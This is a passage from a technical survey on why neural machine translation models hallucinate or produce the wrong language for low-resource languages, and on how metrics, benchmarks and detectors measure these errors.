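The researchers then continued training with a method that avoids exposure bias, Minimum Risk Training. The model produces four translations ỹ of its own for a source x, and training compares each with the human translation y. It then lowers the expected error:

risk = Σ P(ỹ | x) · Δ(ỹ, y), where Δ = 1 − BLEU

The model therefore learns from sentences that contain its own mistakes. The table shows how often the better of two baseline models hallucinated on the non-medical text, with different numbers of candidates in beam search.

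| Candidates kept | Ordinary training | With Minimum Risk Training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 33% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |

With four candidates, the method removed about a fifth of the hallucinations. Exposure bias is therefore probably a cause, but most hallucinations remained. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of exposure bias, because the method rewards whole translations for matching the reference, and that alone could discourage unrelated output.

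In a further test, Wang and Sennrich measured the probability the model gave each word of random medical sentences unrelated to the source. When the source was non-medical, the model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability than the unrelated sentence only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable. Once a translation has started badly, continuing it therefore lowers its probability hardly more than continuing a correct one would.

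This also explains why hallucinations increased when beam search kept more candidates. An unrelated sentence whose first words score poorly is soon dropped if the search keeps only a few candidates, but with more it can remain until its score catches up with the correct translation's. On medical text, the correct translation's early lead is much larger, so this rarely happens.

In one example, the German source is an instruction from the Koran not to listen to those who deny the truth. The model translated it as "Do not drive or use machines", a standard warning from medicine leaflets. The first two words are correct, but the model completed the sentence with wording common in its medical training text. After Minimum Risk Training, the output was "Do not apply to dleugner", which contains a mangled form of the German word for "denier". This is worse English, but the researchers prefer it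 because it is at least an attempt to translate the source.

### Wrong and memorised training pairs

Training data collected from the web contains sentence pairs that aren't translations of each other. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt showed in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) that different kinds of bad pairs cause different kinds of hallucination. They added about 21,000 bad pairs to 160,000 good ones, in four patterns, and trained a small model on each mixture. The table shows how each model translated 21 test sentences from German into English.

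| Wrong pairs added | Result for the 21 sentences |
|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations |
| 21,000 sources, each with its own unrelated translation | 7 hallucinations |
| 21 translations, each paired with 1,000 unrelated sources | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of a training sentence |
| 21 sources, each paired with 1,000 unrelated translations | 16 outputs with wrongly repeated phrases |
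| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | All 21 wrong translations reproduced exactly |

When 1,000 different sources all have the same translation, the model learns that it can produce that sentence whatever the source. This is why the third row shows detached hallucinations copied from the training data. When one source has 1,000 conflicting translations, no single answer is right, and the model falls back on common phrases. One such output begins "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" and then repeats itself.

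The effects were weaker from English into German, where the repeated translations caused only two hallucinations and the repeated sources caused ten repetitive outputs. For the results in the last two rows, the model had been trained on the test sentences paired with wrong translations, so some failure was inevitable.

The wrong pairs hardly changed the models' scores on an ordinary test set. The clean model scored 33.7 BLEU from German into English, and the others scored between 33.3 and 34.0, so BLEU alone would not have revealed a problem.

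Raunak and colleagues also studied correct pairs that a model has memorised. They trained ten models on different random parts of the data. They measured how strongly a pair was memorised by how much better models translated it when it was in their training data than when it wasn't. They put a common word in front of the 100 most memorised source sentences and 100 others. The extra word caused hallucinations for 51 of the memorised sentences and one of the others.

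The most memorised pairs tend to be odd ones, such as *mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam* translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". The size of the effect depends on how memorisation is measured. Counting only exact reproductions of the reference reduced the difference to eight sentences against four.

Evidence from large multilingual models partly supports these findings. Guerreiro and colleagues searched the web text behind M2M-100's training data for the toxic passages that the models kept producing. They found reference translations that matched the passages exactly, as the experiment with repeated translations would lead us to expect. But they didn't remove those passages and retrain the model, so the direct evidence of cause and effect comes from small models.

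The link with memorised sentences is less certain in large models. M2M-100 also hallucinates, though rarely, when a sentence contains a stray word or a spelling mistake, but Guerreiro and colleagues didn't check whether the model had memorised those sentences.

### Narrow and religious training text

Wang and Sennrich's results suggest that a model trained on a single subject may add content that is not in the source when it translates text on another subject. This is a concern for anyone who fine-tunes a model on a New Testament and uses it in a clinic.

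M2M-100 didn't have this problem with medical text, probably because its training data is broad, but that breadth may not prevent it in a language whose only training data is a few thousand verses. None of these studies tested such a language for hallucinations.

Even a large web corpus can be narrow for a particular language. Bapna and colleagues collected text in about 1,500 languages and had volunteers check samples from 72. Northeastern Dinka scored 100 percent for quality, which made the researchers suspicious because a perfect score can mean that the software found only one kind of text, usually religious. Adding small amounts of parallel text, often religious, brought no improvement in their early experiments.

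This fits the prayers that language models inserted into translations from Dinka and Fulfulde, although the training data of those models is secret.

### Where the explanations compete

If bad sentence pairs in the training data are the main cause of hallucination, hallucinated sentences should often match training text, and cleaning the data should get rid of them. If exposure bias is the main cause, a model trained on clean data should still drift from the source after an early mistake.

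Each study has a result that the other's explanation does not easily account for. Wang and Sennrich reduced hallucinations without changing the data. Raunak and colleagues' clean model had the usual exposure bias but produced no hallucinations for the 21 sentences, even though they came from a different corpus and it translated them much worse than its normal test set. Twenty-one sentences are too few to rule out exposure bias, and the change of subject was probably smaller than the change from medicine to the Koran.

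Poor representation of the source and exposure bias probably both contribute, at different points. The first makes a wrong start more likely, and the second lets the model continue in the wrong direction. The training data determines the content that follows, whether a leaflet warning or a memorised insult. No one has yet trained versions of a large multilingual model that differ in only one of these factors, so their relative importance for low-resource languages is unknown.

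### Polluted data and output in the wrong language

Text collected as Dogri contained Hindi, and text collected for other languages has similar problems. Language identification software mislabels few sentences, but the web has so much more English than Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea, that even a tiny error rate can produce more mislabeled English than real Tok Pisin. Bapna and colleagues initially collected 1.3 billion "Tok Pisin" sentences, and over 99.7 percent were standard English. Most contained the word "long", which is also a common function word in Tok Pisin.

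The volunteers found that, even after several rounds of filtering, an average of 16 percent of the text in their samples was in the wrong language. Close relatives of large languages, such as varieties of Arabic, were the worst affected.

A model trained on such a mixture learns to produce Danish as if it were Kalaallisut, the main language of Greenland. Many of the team's translations into Kalaallisut were Danish, and many into Sanskrit were Hindi. Translations into Nigerian Pidgin often came out as US slang, and one turned "She said to herself" into an obscene insult.

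The problem grew when the researchers trained a smaller model on the output of the larger one, a technique called distillation. They wrote filters for the unwanted text and recorded how much each filter removed.

| Language | Unwanted text | Original data | Model's translations of clean English | Model's translations of noisy web English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | US slang | 8% | 20% | – |
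| Kalaallisut | Danish | 14% | 18% | 30% |
| Sanskrit | Hindi | 13% | 16% | 37% |

The most extreme case was in translation from Japanese to English. One Amharic phrase appeared in 0.0004 percent of the original data and in 1 percent of the model's output, about 2,500 times as often.

Bapna and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that the larger model had already trained on its own translations, which can create a feedback loop where each round adds to the errors of the last. The other is that the English sentences used for distillation may have differed from the original training data. The figures are higher for noisy English, so the choice of sentences seems to matter, but a feedback loop is still possible.

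Raunak and colleagues saw similar growth in their small models. They estimated the number of hallucinations by counting sentence pairs whose output didn't match the source and was repeated or appeared for several different sources. The original data contained 41 such pairs. When models translated the same sentences again for distillation, the number rose to 120 for a model without added noise and 688 for the model trained on repeated wrong translations. The latter model's counterpart for the other direction produced about 7,300 suspected hallucinations when it back-translated a million English sentences.

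This matters most for low-resource languages, where the models that produce back-translations are weakest.

Polluted data causes only some of the output in the wrong language, which researchers call off-target output. *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding* (Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi, 2023) discusses this problem, which earlier work links to the large amount of English in multilingual training data. Models also copy the source, partly because some training pairs contain copied text, and once a model has started to copy, it is very likely to continue.

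Off-target output, meaning text in the wrong language, is uncommon in M2M-100 but concentrated in a few translation directions. In a test of 57 directions, the smallest version of the model produced English by mistake in 260 of 57,684 translations, or 0.5 percent. From Afrikaans into Zulu, the rate was 9.1 percent.

A model can also perform the wrong task. One of the Google team's larger models had learned to infer from the source language whether to translate or repair damaged text, and it sometimes copied a sentence instead of translating it. The researchers fixed this by adding a token that names the task.

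mT5 is prone to switching languages in a different way. When Xue and colleagues fine-tuned it only on English questions and answers, it sometimes answered questions in other languages partly in English. Fine-tuning had taught it to write English, and mT5 has no language code to counteract that. Mixing some of the original multilingual gap-filling into fine-tuning reduced the problem. A similar drift seems possible whenever someone fine-tunes mT5 in one direction only.

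### Filtering the training data

Bapna and colleagues tested whether bad data is to blame by removing it from synthetic training data. They translated each sentence into the other language and back, and discarded the pair if the result differed too much from the original. They also discarded sentences that their software identified as being in the wrong language.

For most languages, filtering changed chrF by less than half a point. But the score rose from 27.8 to 35.8 for English into Kalaallisut, by 2.7 points for English into Nigerian Pidgin, and by 5.3 points for Nigerian Pidgin into English. Both are among the languages with known pollution, so filtering apparently helps where there is something to remove. The researchers didn't count hallucinations, so the gains may come mainly from fewer sentences in the wrong language.

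Filters have limits for very small languages. Round-trip translation requires a model that already handles the language fairly well, and every correct sentence a filter discards is hard to replace. For a corpus of a few thousand pairs, having speakers read the pairs is more practical.

### SMaLL100's short decoder and balanced data

SMaLL100's three-layer decoder and balanced training data may explain why it hallucinates less than M2M-100. In *SMaLL-100*, Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues (2022) kept 12 encoder layers and shortened the decoder mainly for speed. They also moved the target language code from the decoder to the encoder. They trained the model on 100,000 sentence pairs for each language pair, repeating data where they had fewer. The total of 456 million sentence pairs is less than 6 percent of M2M-100's data.

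Guerreiro and colleagues confirmed with ALTI+ that SMaLL100 relies more on the source than M2M-100 does. SMaLL100's source contribution was consistently higher and stayed similar for high- and low-resource languages, while M2M-100's dropped for low-resource ones.

It isn't clear which change reduced hallucinations, because SMaLL100 combined the short decoder, the position of the language code, the balanced data and the training on a larger model's output. Mohammadshahi and colleagues also trained a version without the larger model's output. On language pairs that include a low-resource language, it averaged 8.4 spBLEU, compared with 10.7 for SMaLL100 and 7.3 for the smallest M2M-100. A count of that version's hallucinations would help to separate the causes, but neither team published one.

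SMaLL100 also has serious problems in harder translation directions. When Sennrich and colleagues tested translation between Afrikaans, Asturian, Croatian, Pashto, Urdu and Zulu, 11.2 percent of SMaLL100's output contained repetition loops, compared with 16.9 percent for the smallest M2M-100.

### Penalising output that would suit any source

A hallucination that ignores the source should be about as likely with a different source. Sennrich and colleagues use this to change how a model chooses its words, without retraining it. At each step, they also give the model a random other sentence X′ in place of the real source X, and subtract part of the probability that results. They then look for the translation Y with the lowest score:

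s(Y, X) = Σᵢ −log( p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X) − λ · p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X′) )

The strength of the penalty, λ, is 0.7. In the example of the teacher, with a source weight of 0.3, the model gave "window" 0.41 and "book" 0.59. Suppose the random sentence favours neither word, so it gives each 0.5 on its own. The model's probabilities with that sentence are then 0.29 for "window" and 0.71 for "book". The calculation becomes

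- window: 0.41 − 0.7 × 0.29 = 0.21
- book: 0.59 − 0.7 × 0.71 = 0.09

The model now chooses "window". "Book" was likely with any source, so it loses most of its probability.

This penalty doesn't reduce output in the wrong language and can increase it. The number of M2M-100 translations that came out in English rose from 260 to 375, probably because a good translation into English still depends closely on the source. The researchers therefore added a second, weaker penalty for words that would also be likely if the language code were set to English or the source language, which reduced the number to 88.

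The table shows the combined effect of both penalties across all 57 translation directions, most of which involve low-resource languages. A chrF below 10 is a rough sign that the output is hallucinated or in the wrong language.

| | M2M-100 (418 million), normal | With penalties | SMaLL100, normal | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF below 10 | 7.3% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| Repetition loops | 9.3% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 1.5% |
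| Average chrF | 39.0 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 42.7 |
| Average chrF, high-resource directions | 61.3 | 60.7 | 62.5 | 62.0 |

Far fewer translations fail completely, but average quality improves by less than two points. The model is still weak in languages such as Zulu, so many of the translations that no longer fail completely are presumably still poor. High-resource directions get slightly worse, since they had almost no hallucinations to remove. Translation also takes more computation, because the model has to calculate extra probabilities at every step.

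The choice of random sentence hardly matters, since the average score barely changed when the researchers repeated the experiment with different ones. The penalty for the wrong language also reduced how much English Llama 2, a general language model, wrote when asked for German.

Unlike Minimum Risk Training, the method doesn't require access to the training process, so someone with a fine-tuned NLLB-200 could try it right away. But the only dedicated translation models in the published results are M2M-100 and SMaLL100, and the results cover only languages included in those models' pretraining data.

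### Switching to another system

Another approach is to detect a hallucination and retranslate the sentence with a different model. Guerreiro and colleagues tested several replacement models. When one M2M-100 model hallucinated, an M2M-100 model of a different size could often fix a repetition loop but was less successful with detached hallucinations.

The most likely reason is that these models learned from the same data. If one model learned from a bad pair to connect a kind of sentence with an unrelated translation, the others probably did too. Loops more often arise by accident during decoding, so another model may avoid them. The largest M2M-100 had particular trouble repairing SMaLL100's detached hallucinations, which suggests that SMaLL100 had learned some of them from it.

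The M2M-100 models also share an architecture, which is another possible explanation besides their shared data. SMaLL100, which has a different design and was trained on only a small part of that data, was better at replacing detached hallucinations than at replacing loops.

Models from outside the M2M-100 family helped much more. The 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200 generally gave the best replacement translations for low- and mid-resource languages. The 2023 version of ChatGPT was usually worse than NLLB-200 but better than another M2M-100 model.

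The approach depends on detecting the hallucination first. Loops are easy to detect, but ALTI+ requires access to a model's internal calculations, which companies don't provide for commercial systems. The approach also requires a second system that knows the language. For Efik, the obvious replacement for a fine-tuned mT5 is a fine-tuned NLLB-200, but if both were fine-tuned on the same 10,398 pairs, they may have learned the same mistakes.

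## How these errors are measured and what the scores miss

A user has to find a hallucination before replacing it with another system's translation. BLEU and chrF can't detect hallucinations in newly translated text because they require a reference translation, which the user doesn't have. Even on a test set with references, neither score accounts for how much harm a difference from the reference could do.

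### One wrong word in twelve

Suppose the 12-word reference translation is "The nurse gave Otu two tablets of the new medicine this morning". One system writes "a new medicine" instead of "the new medicine" and gets everything else right. Another writes "Obi" instead of "Otu", so the record names the wrong patient.

BLEU counts how many of a translation's word sequences, from one to four words long, also occur in the reference translation. A wrong word stops every sequence that contains it from matching, whatever the word means. Two translations that differ only in which wrong word they use at the same point therefore have identical counts.

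| Length of sequence | In the translation | Also in the reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 12 | 11 | 0.92 |
| 2 words | 11 | 9 | 0.82 |
| 3 words | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 4 words | 9 | 5 | 0.56 |

BLEU is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty for translations shorter than the reference, which doesn't apply here:

BLEU = (11/12 · 9/11 · 7/10 · 5/9)^(1/4) ≈ 0.73, or 73 on the usual scale

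An error at the end of a sentence lowers BLEU less than one in the middle because fewer word sequences contain it. With "this evening" instead of "this morning", the shares of matching sequences are 11/12, 10/11, 9/10 and 8/9, and BLEU is 90. The time of the dose is wrong, but the translation scores 17 points higher than the one with a harmless "a".

BLEU adds up the counts from every sentence in the test set before calculating the shares, so one wrong patient in a thousand sentences barely changes the score. The hit rate and M-ETA are more sensitive because they score only selected words, but someone has to select them in advance.

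### Long words and closely related languages

In Kalaallisut, a whole English sentence can become two words. Bapna and colleagues give the example "Without my car, I wouldn't be able to get to work", which is *Biileqanngikkuma suliartorsinnaanavianngilanga*. If a system gets one ending wrong, half the words no longer match and neither does the only pair. chrF still gives credit for the rest of the word, because it counts sequences of one to six characters:

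chrF = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R), with β = 2

P is the share of the translation's character sequences that occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation. Setting β to 2 gives R more weight, so chrF penalises invented additions less than omissions. A translation that contains the whole reference plus an equal amount of invented text has a P of about 0.5 and an R of 1, so it scores about 83. One that is correct but leaves out half the content scores about 56.

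Bapna and colleagues' results show how far chrF and BLEU can diverge. Translation from English into Bhojpuri, a close relative of Hindi, scored 42.7 on chrF and 16.7 on BLEU. Translation into Kalaallisut scored about two points lower on chrF, at 40.6, but only 5.3 on BLEU. Tigrinya scored only 22.1 on chrF, although human raters gave the translations very high marks and native speakers confirmed that the references were good. The researchers couldn't explain this.

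Partial credit can inflate scores when a system writes in the wrong variety of a language. Translation into Nigerian Pidgin scored about 60 on chrF and 35 on BLEU, both high for this group of languages. But raters put 20 percent of the output in the lowest category, for nonsense or the wrong language, and native speakers confirmed that the translations were unusable. The model often produced US slang, which shares most of its spelling with Pidgin. Krio, Maithili and Bhojpuri showed the same mismatch between scores and ratings, though speakers considered those translations just about usable.

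One simple check is to score the untranslated source against the reference. For a pair like Tegalan and Indonesian, which share many words, this would show how much of a high score could come from copying.

Evaluators can also run language identification software on the output to check that it is in the right language. Alastruey and colleagues compared metrics in 144 translation directions and found that adjusting scores for the detected language improved evaluation of translation into lower-resource languages. This kind of adjustment worked less well for Bapna and colleagues, who translated English sentences into each language and back, then scored the result against the original. For translation from English, the correlation between this score and chrF was 0.46, but it fell to 0.12 when they multiplied the score by the share of translations detected as being in the right language. They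 blame the software, which often mistook Bosnian for Croatian. But chrF also gives credit to translations in the wrong variety, so even accurate language detection could lower the correlation.

### What is wrong with FLORES+

All these scores rely on the reference translation being correct. FLORES+, the current version of FLORES-200, covers over 200 languages and is supposed to have a translation quality above 90 percent. For *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), Taguchi, Mai and colleagues asked one native speaker of each of four languages to recheck 50 FLORES+ sentences. In their quality score, a sentence gets full marks if it is correct, two-thirds for a minor error, one-third for a major error and nothing for a critical one.

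| Language | Correct sentences, out of 50 | Sentences with a critical error | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76% |
| Asante Twi (Ghana) | 27 | 0 | 70% |
| South Azerbaijani (West Asia) | 12 | 1 | 64% |
| Jinghpaw (Myanmar) | 1 | 13 | 40% |

The South Azerbaijani errors were mostly spelling mistakes, but the Jinghpaw ones were far more serious. In one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement because of the traffic. In the Jinghpaw reference, people are told to organise the houses that blocked the way. A system that translated the English correctly would lose points for not matching this reference.

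The study used one annotator and 50 sentences per language, which is too few to establish the error rate of the whole benchmark. The 90 percent comparison is also inexact, because the benchmark's creators didn't explain how they calculated their score. But a harsh annotator alone is very unlikely to explain a result of one correct sentence in 50.

Taguchi and colleagues also tested how much a system could score by copying names. They had GPT-4o extract the names from each English sentence and submitted them as the translation, followed by the word "dummy" 50 times to avoid the penalty for short output. The average BLEU was tiny, at 0.29 out of 100, though the researchers consider it a weakness of the benchmark. The padding also makes a high score impossible, since a translation with three correct names and 50 dummy words can match on only 3 of its 53 words. The test shows that copied names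 can raise BLEU above zero, but not how much they add to a real system's score.

Their fine-tuning experiment is more informative. They fine-tuned the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200 on about 162,000 Jinghpaw-English pairs, including folktales, dictionary examples and filtered web data. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Test set | Into English, before | After | Into Jinghpaw, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
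| FLORES+ | 12.8 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Folktales and oral history | 2.3 | 12.9 | 3.7 | 11.4 |
| Dialogues from a language textbook | 17.4 | 23.4 | 13.1 | 21.2 |

After fine-tuning, the model scored much worse on FLORES+ but better on folktales and dialogues, so FLORES+ alone would have missed the gains. The gain on folktales is unsurprising because the training data contained similar stories. The dialogues are better evidence of real improvement, though there are only 222 of them. The experiment doesn't show why the FLORES+ score fell. Bad reference translations could be responsible, but training on folktales may also have made the model worse at translating news.

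Taguchi and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks use sentences that are less technical, contain fewer names and depend less on English-speaking culture. The annotators had struggled with "pit stop" and "net point", and Jinghpaw has no native word for the season of spring. But a benchmark with few names can't detect errors like "Gujarat" for Gojam, so it would need a separate test for them.

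### Weighting errors by severity

Human annotators can separate a wrong article from a wrong patient. Under MQM they mark each error as, for example, minor, major or critical, and a formula converts the marks into a score. Taguchi and colleagues used this version:

score = 1 − (minor + 5 · major + 10 · critical) / words

The wrong article in the 12-word sentence is a minor error, so that translation scores 1 − 1/12, or 92 percent. The wrong patient is a critical error, so the other translation scores 1 − 10/12, or 17 percent, although both have a BLEU score of 73.

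The score depends heavily on the formula. From the same annotations, Asante Twi's FLORES+ sentences score 70 percent when each sentence gets a single mark, well below the 90 percent standard, but 94 percent with the word-based formula. A serious error also lowers the score less in a longer text. A 100-word leaflet scores 90 percent whether it has ten minor errors or one fatal mistake in the dose, so a critical error is best reported separately.

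*SiniticMTError* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives a minor error one point and a major one five, with no critical level. Its annotators marked 8,855 errors in 1,402 sentences that NLLB-200 had translated from English into Cantonese. Only 17 percent of the errors were major, but with these weights they account for about half the total penalty. The categories can also hide name errors, because a mistranslated name such as "Gujarat" would be counted as a spelling error, along with typing mistakes.

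### When annotators disagree

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSA-COMET*, collected over 63,000 human judgements of news translations into 13 African languages. Two native speakers per language marked errors and scored each translation from 0 to 100. They had passed a test that required them to agree with each other at least 80 percent of the time. Even so, when both scored the same 300 translations, their scores correlated at 0.76 for Twi but only 0.31 for Igbo and 0.25 for Zulu.

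This limits how closely any metric can match annotators' scores. Suppose each score is the true quality plus random error, and the error is about the same size for every annotator. If the correlation between two annotators is r, a perfect metric's correlation with either one is only √r. That is 0.87 for Twi and 0.5 for Zulu, so a Zulu metric that reaches 0.5 could be perfect or could have learned one annotator's habits.

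When researchers compare systems, averaging over many sentences reduces the effect of random disagreement between annotators, but not of systematic disagreement, such as when one annotator counts every loanword as an error. Agreement was also low in the Amharic study by Alemyehu and colleagues. They found that for translation into Amharic, the smallest NLLB-200 model ranked second of four by severity-weighted errors but last by BLEU. With so few annotators, it is hard to say which ranking to trust.

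Agreement can be low even when people rank translations carefully, because translations that differ little are harder to rank. The Zulu translations, for example, were generally good. Li and colleagues left Igbo, Zulu and Lingala out of their test set but kept them for training.

### Learned metrics for low-resource languages

Metrics such as COMET are trained on human scores. They can recognise a correct paraphrase that BLEU would mark down, but they need to have been trained on the language. Li and colleagues trained SSA-COMET on their human judgements and tested it on ten languages. One of these, Emakhuwa, spoken in Mozambique, was missing from both their training data and the underlying model's pretraining data. AfriScience-MT later used SSA-COMET as its main score. The table shows the rank correlation with human scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

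| Metric | Average | Kikuyu | Emakhuwa |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| BLEU | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| chrF++ | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| AfriCOMET, an earlier African version | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| MetricX-24, built on mT5 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| SSA-COMET | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.33 |

Ordinary COMET is worse than BLEU on average, so there is little reason to trust its scores for an African language. SSA-COMET does as well as Gemini and costs far less to run, but it does worse than even chrF++ on Emakhuwa, which it wasn't trained on. It wasn't trained on Efik either, so chrF++ may be the safer choice there until someone collects human judgements. The two general language models did better on Emakhuwa, and both are from 2025, so current ones may be more accurate.

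These correlations are probably too high. Before testing, Li and colleagues tried to discard careless annotations by removing translations that ranked in the top fifth by human score but the bottom fifth by chrF, or the reverse. But a translation with one serious error, such as the wrong patient's name, can also have a high chrF and a low human score. The filter may therefore have removed some of the cases that are hardest for automatic metrics.

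Other studies also find that metrics agree less with human judgments when the low-resource language is the target. Singh and colleagues found that chrF++ agreed best with human judgments for Bhili, but its rank correlation was only 0.31 to 0.36 for translation out of Bhili and 0.20 to 0.25 for translation into it. Across 144 translation directions, Alastruey and colleagues found evaluation hardest when the target was low-resource.

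Learned metrics can also give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language. Abdulmumin and colleagues report chrF alongside SSA-COMET because a large gap between the two scores reveals this error. This check should work when a model writes English instead of Yoruba, but probably not when it writes Hindi instead of Dogri, since chrF would also be high.

### Finding hallucinations without a reference

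A detector estimates from the source and the translation alone whether something is wrong. Researchers have tried several signals:

- the translation model's own average log-probability per token, which is low when the model was unsure;
- the source contribution, estimated with ALTI+;
- the similarity between a vector for the source and one for the translation, from a model such as LaBSE that represents sentences from many languages in one space;
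- whether the source and the translation logically imply each other, according to a model trained on such judgements (XNLI).

*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) is the benchmark that made it possible to compare these methods across languages. It contains translations by the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200 in 18 directions, with 2,865 examples according to *OTTAWA* (2024). It pairs English with five high-resource languages and three low-resource ones (Kashmiri, Yoruba and Manipuri, also called Meiteilon), and it also pairs Yoruba with Spanish. Professional translators marked hallucinated and omitted words. They counted a word as hallucinated only if they could find no plausible link to the source, so translating "tomatoes" as "yams" would count as a mistranslation.

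Dale and colleagues deliberately picked many suspicious translations, so the benchmark doesn't show how often NLLB-200 hallucinates. In the low-resource pairs, hallucinations were more common in translations from English, as with M2M-100. But the English source texts, unlike the low-resource ones, included messy online comments, which could explain the difference.

The researchers scored each detector on pairs of translations whose errors differed in severity. The score is the share of pairs in which the detector ranked the worse translation as more suspicious, so random guessing gives 0.5. The table covers hallucinations and omissions together.

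| Signal | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sentence similarity (LaBSE) | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Logical implication (XNLI) | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Sentence similarity trained on quality ratings (BLASER-QE) | 0.85 | 0.79 |

LaBSE and XNLI are much less accurate on languages for which they had little training data. The model's probability and the source contribution are more reliable there, since they come from the translation model itself. For hallucinations alone, the best score was 0.89 in high-resource languages and 0.79 in low-resource ones. A detector based on attention weights had worked well in an earlier German-English study but did little better than guessing here, averaging 0.53.

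The probability a model assigns to its own translation can be a poor sign of hallucination when the input is short. NLLB-200 correctly translated the exclamation "Jeez" into Spanish as *Dios mío*, but assigned the translation such a low probability that it looked like a hallucination.

### A detector for Sinhala

HalOmi doesn't include Sinhala, and no one had labelled hallucinations in Sinhala-English translations. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke therefore manufactured their own training data. They took 7,500 Sinhala sentences with correct English translations and planned five corrupted versions of each, which made 45,000 rows including the originals. They corrupted the English in five ways:

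- swapping a name for another of the same type;
- replacing a word with its opposite;
- exchanging subject and object, so that "The manager contacted the client" became "The client contacted the manager";
- changing a number;
- having NLLB-200 rewrite the English with a lot of randomness.

Many rows received two corruptions. The changed words were then labelled as errors automatically by comparing each version with the original English. Spelling variants such as "color" for "colour" were exempt, but synonyms introduced by the random rewriting were not. As a result, the detector tends to flag harmless paraphrases. About 4,900 of the planned versions kept the correct English because the corruption failed or a filter rejected it.

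The researchers fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder, on about 10,500 of the rows. The model takes the Sinhala and the English together as input and labels each English word. On test sentences not used in training, 84.5 percent of the words it flagged were real errors, and it found 83.7 percent of the errors.

They then combined three signals into one score:

E = w₁ · D + w₂ · U + w₃ · (1 − S)

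D is the share of words that the detector flags, U is the translation model's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and S is LaBSE's similarity between source and translation. Their initial weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Tuning on separate data changed them to 0.9, 0 and 0.1, which drops U.

For example, suppose the detector flags only the wrong name in the 12-word sentence, so D is 1/12, and the model was fairly confident, so U is 0.3. A second translation is correct but unusual, so D is 0 and U is 0.6. S is 0.9 for both translations.

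| Translation | Initial weights | Tuned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name, confident model | 0.15 | 0.085 |
| Correct, unsure model | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The initial weights make the correct translation look worse. In the real test, they gave an F1 score of 0.927 for whole sentences, where F1 balances missed errors against false alarms. The detector alone scored 0.963, and the tuned combination did no better. The tuned combination improved only the ranking of sentences by risk, from 0.972 to 0.979 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

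These figures are far higher than HalOmi's, but the test is much easier because half of its sentences contain errors and all of the errors are artificial. To check whether the detector was merely recognising odd English, the researchers paired correct translations with the wrong Sinhala sentence. The detector flagged all of them, compared with 4.5 percent when the source was right, so it does use the source. But a version trained without any Sinhala still achieved an F1 of 0.62 on individual words, against 0.84 for the full detector, so the corruptions also leave clues in the English.

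Even a 4.5 percent false-alarm rate is a problem when hallucinations are rare. If 10 of 1,000 translations are hallucinated and the detector finds them all, it will also flag about 45 of the other 990, so about four in five alarms will be false.

Ignoring the model's uncertainty may not suit real translations either. In HalOmi, uncertainty detected natural hallucinations better than source contribution did (0.79 to 0.74). The order reversed (0.72 to 0.83) when Dale and colleagues provoked hallucinations by weakening the link between encoder and decoder. A model's confidence is more informative about its own mistakes, but most of the Sinhala errors are edits that no translation model produced. The researchers also summed the log-probabilities without dividing by length, which makes long sentences look uncertain. Settling the question would require translations with errors marked by Sinhala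 speakers.

### Language models as judges

A general language model can judge translations without special training data, but it is better at scoring them than at locating their errors. When Li and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark errors before giving a score, the correlation between its scores and human scores fell from 0.63 to 0.59.

Liu and colleagues compared how five language models and human annotators marked errors in NLLB-200's Chinese output. Gemini 2.5 Pro's severity-weighted scores correlated best with the annotators' scores, at 0.45 for Mandarin and 0.35 for Cantonese, while one smaller model's correlation for Cantonese was 0.00. When Gemini marked a major error in a Cantonese translation, the annotators had marked one in the same place only 20 percent of the time, so a reviewer who followed its marks would spend most of the time on text with no major error.

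Detectors that read a model's internal signals may cope better with low-resource languages. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested such detectors on question answering in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The language models gave many more wrong answers in the lower-resource languages, but the drop in the detectors' accuracy was often several times smaller. However, detectors trained only on English did poorly in the other languages and needed labelled examples in those languages too.

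## What the errors suggest about how the models generalise

Some abilities carry over to low-resource languages better than others, and the translation errors suggest four patterns:

- Models transfer grammar and fluency more easily than the exact meanings of words.
- They translate a small language better if it is related to a well-resourced one.
- Grammar rules and vocabulary are separate obstacles.
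- Larger models do better but still make the same kinds of errors.

Much of the evidence for these patterns comes from individual sentences that researchers chose to publish. These examples show that an error can happen, but testing a general pattern requires studies that count errors or change one factor at a time.

### Grammar and exact meaning

Google's 6-billion-parameter model translated a sentence about a lion and a tiger into grammatical English about rabbits, snakes and epilepsy. The model had already learned English grammar from huge amounts of English text, so this fluency doesn't show that grammar transfers between languages. Output in the low-resource language would be a better test.

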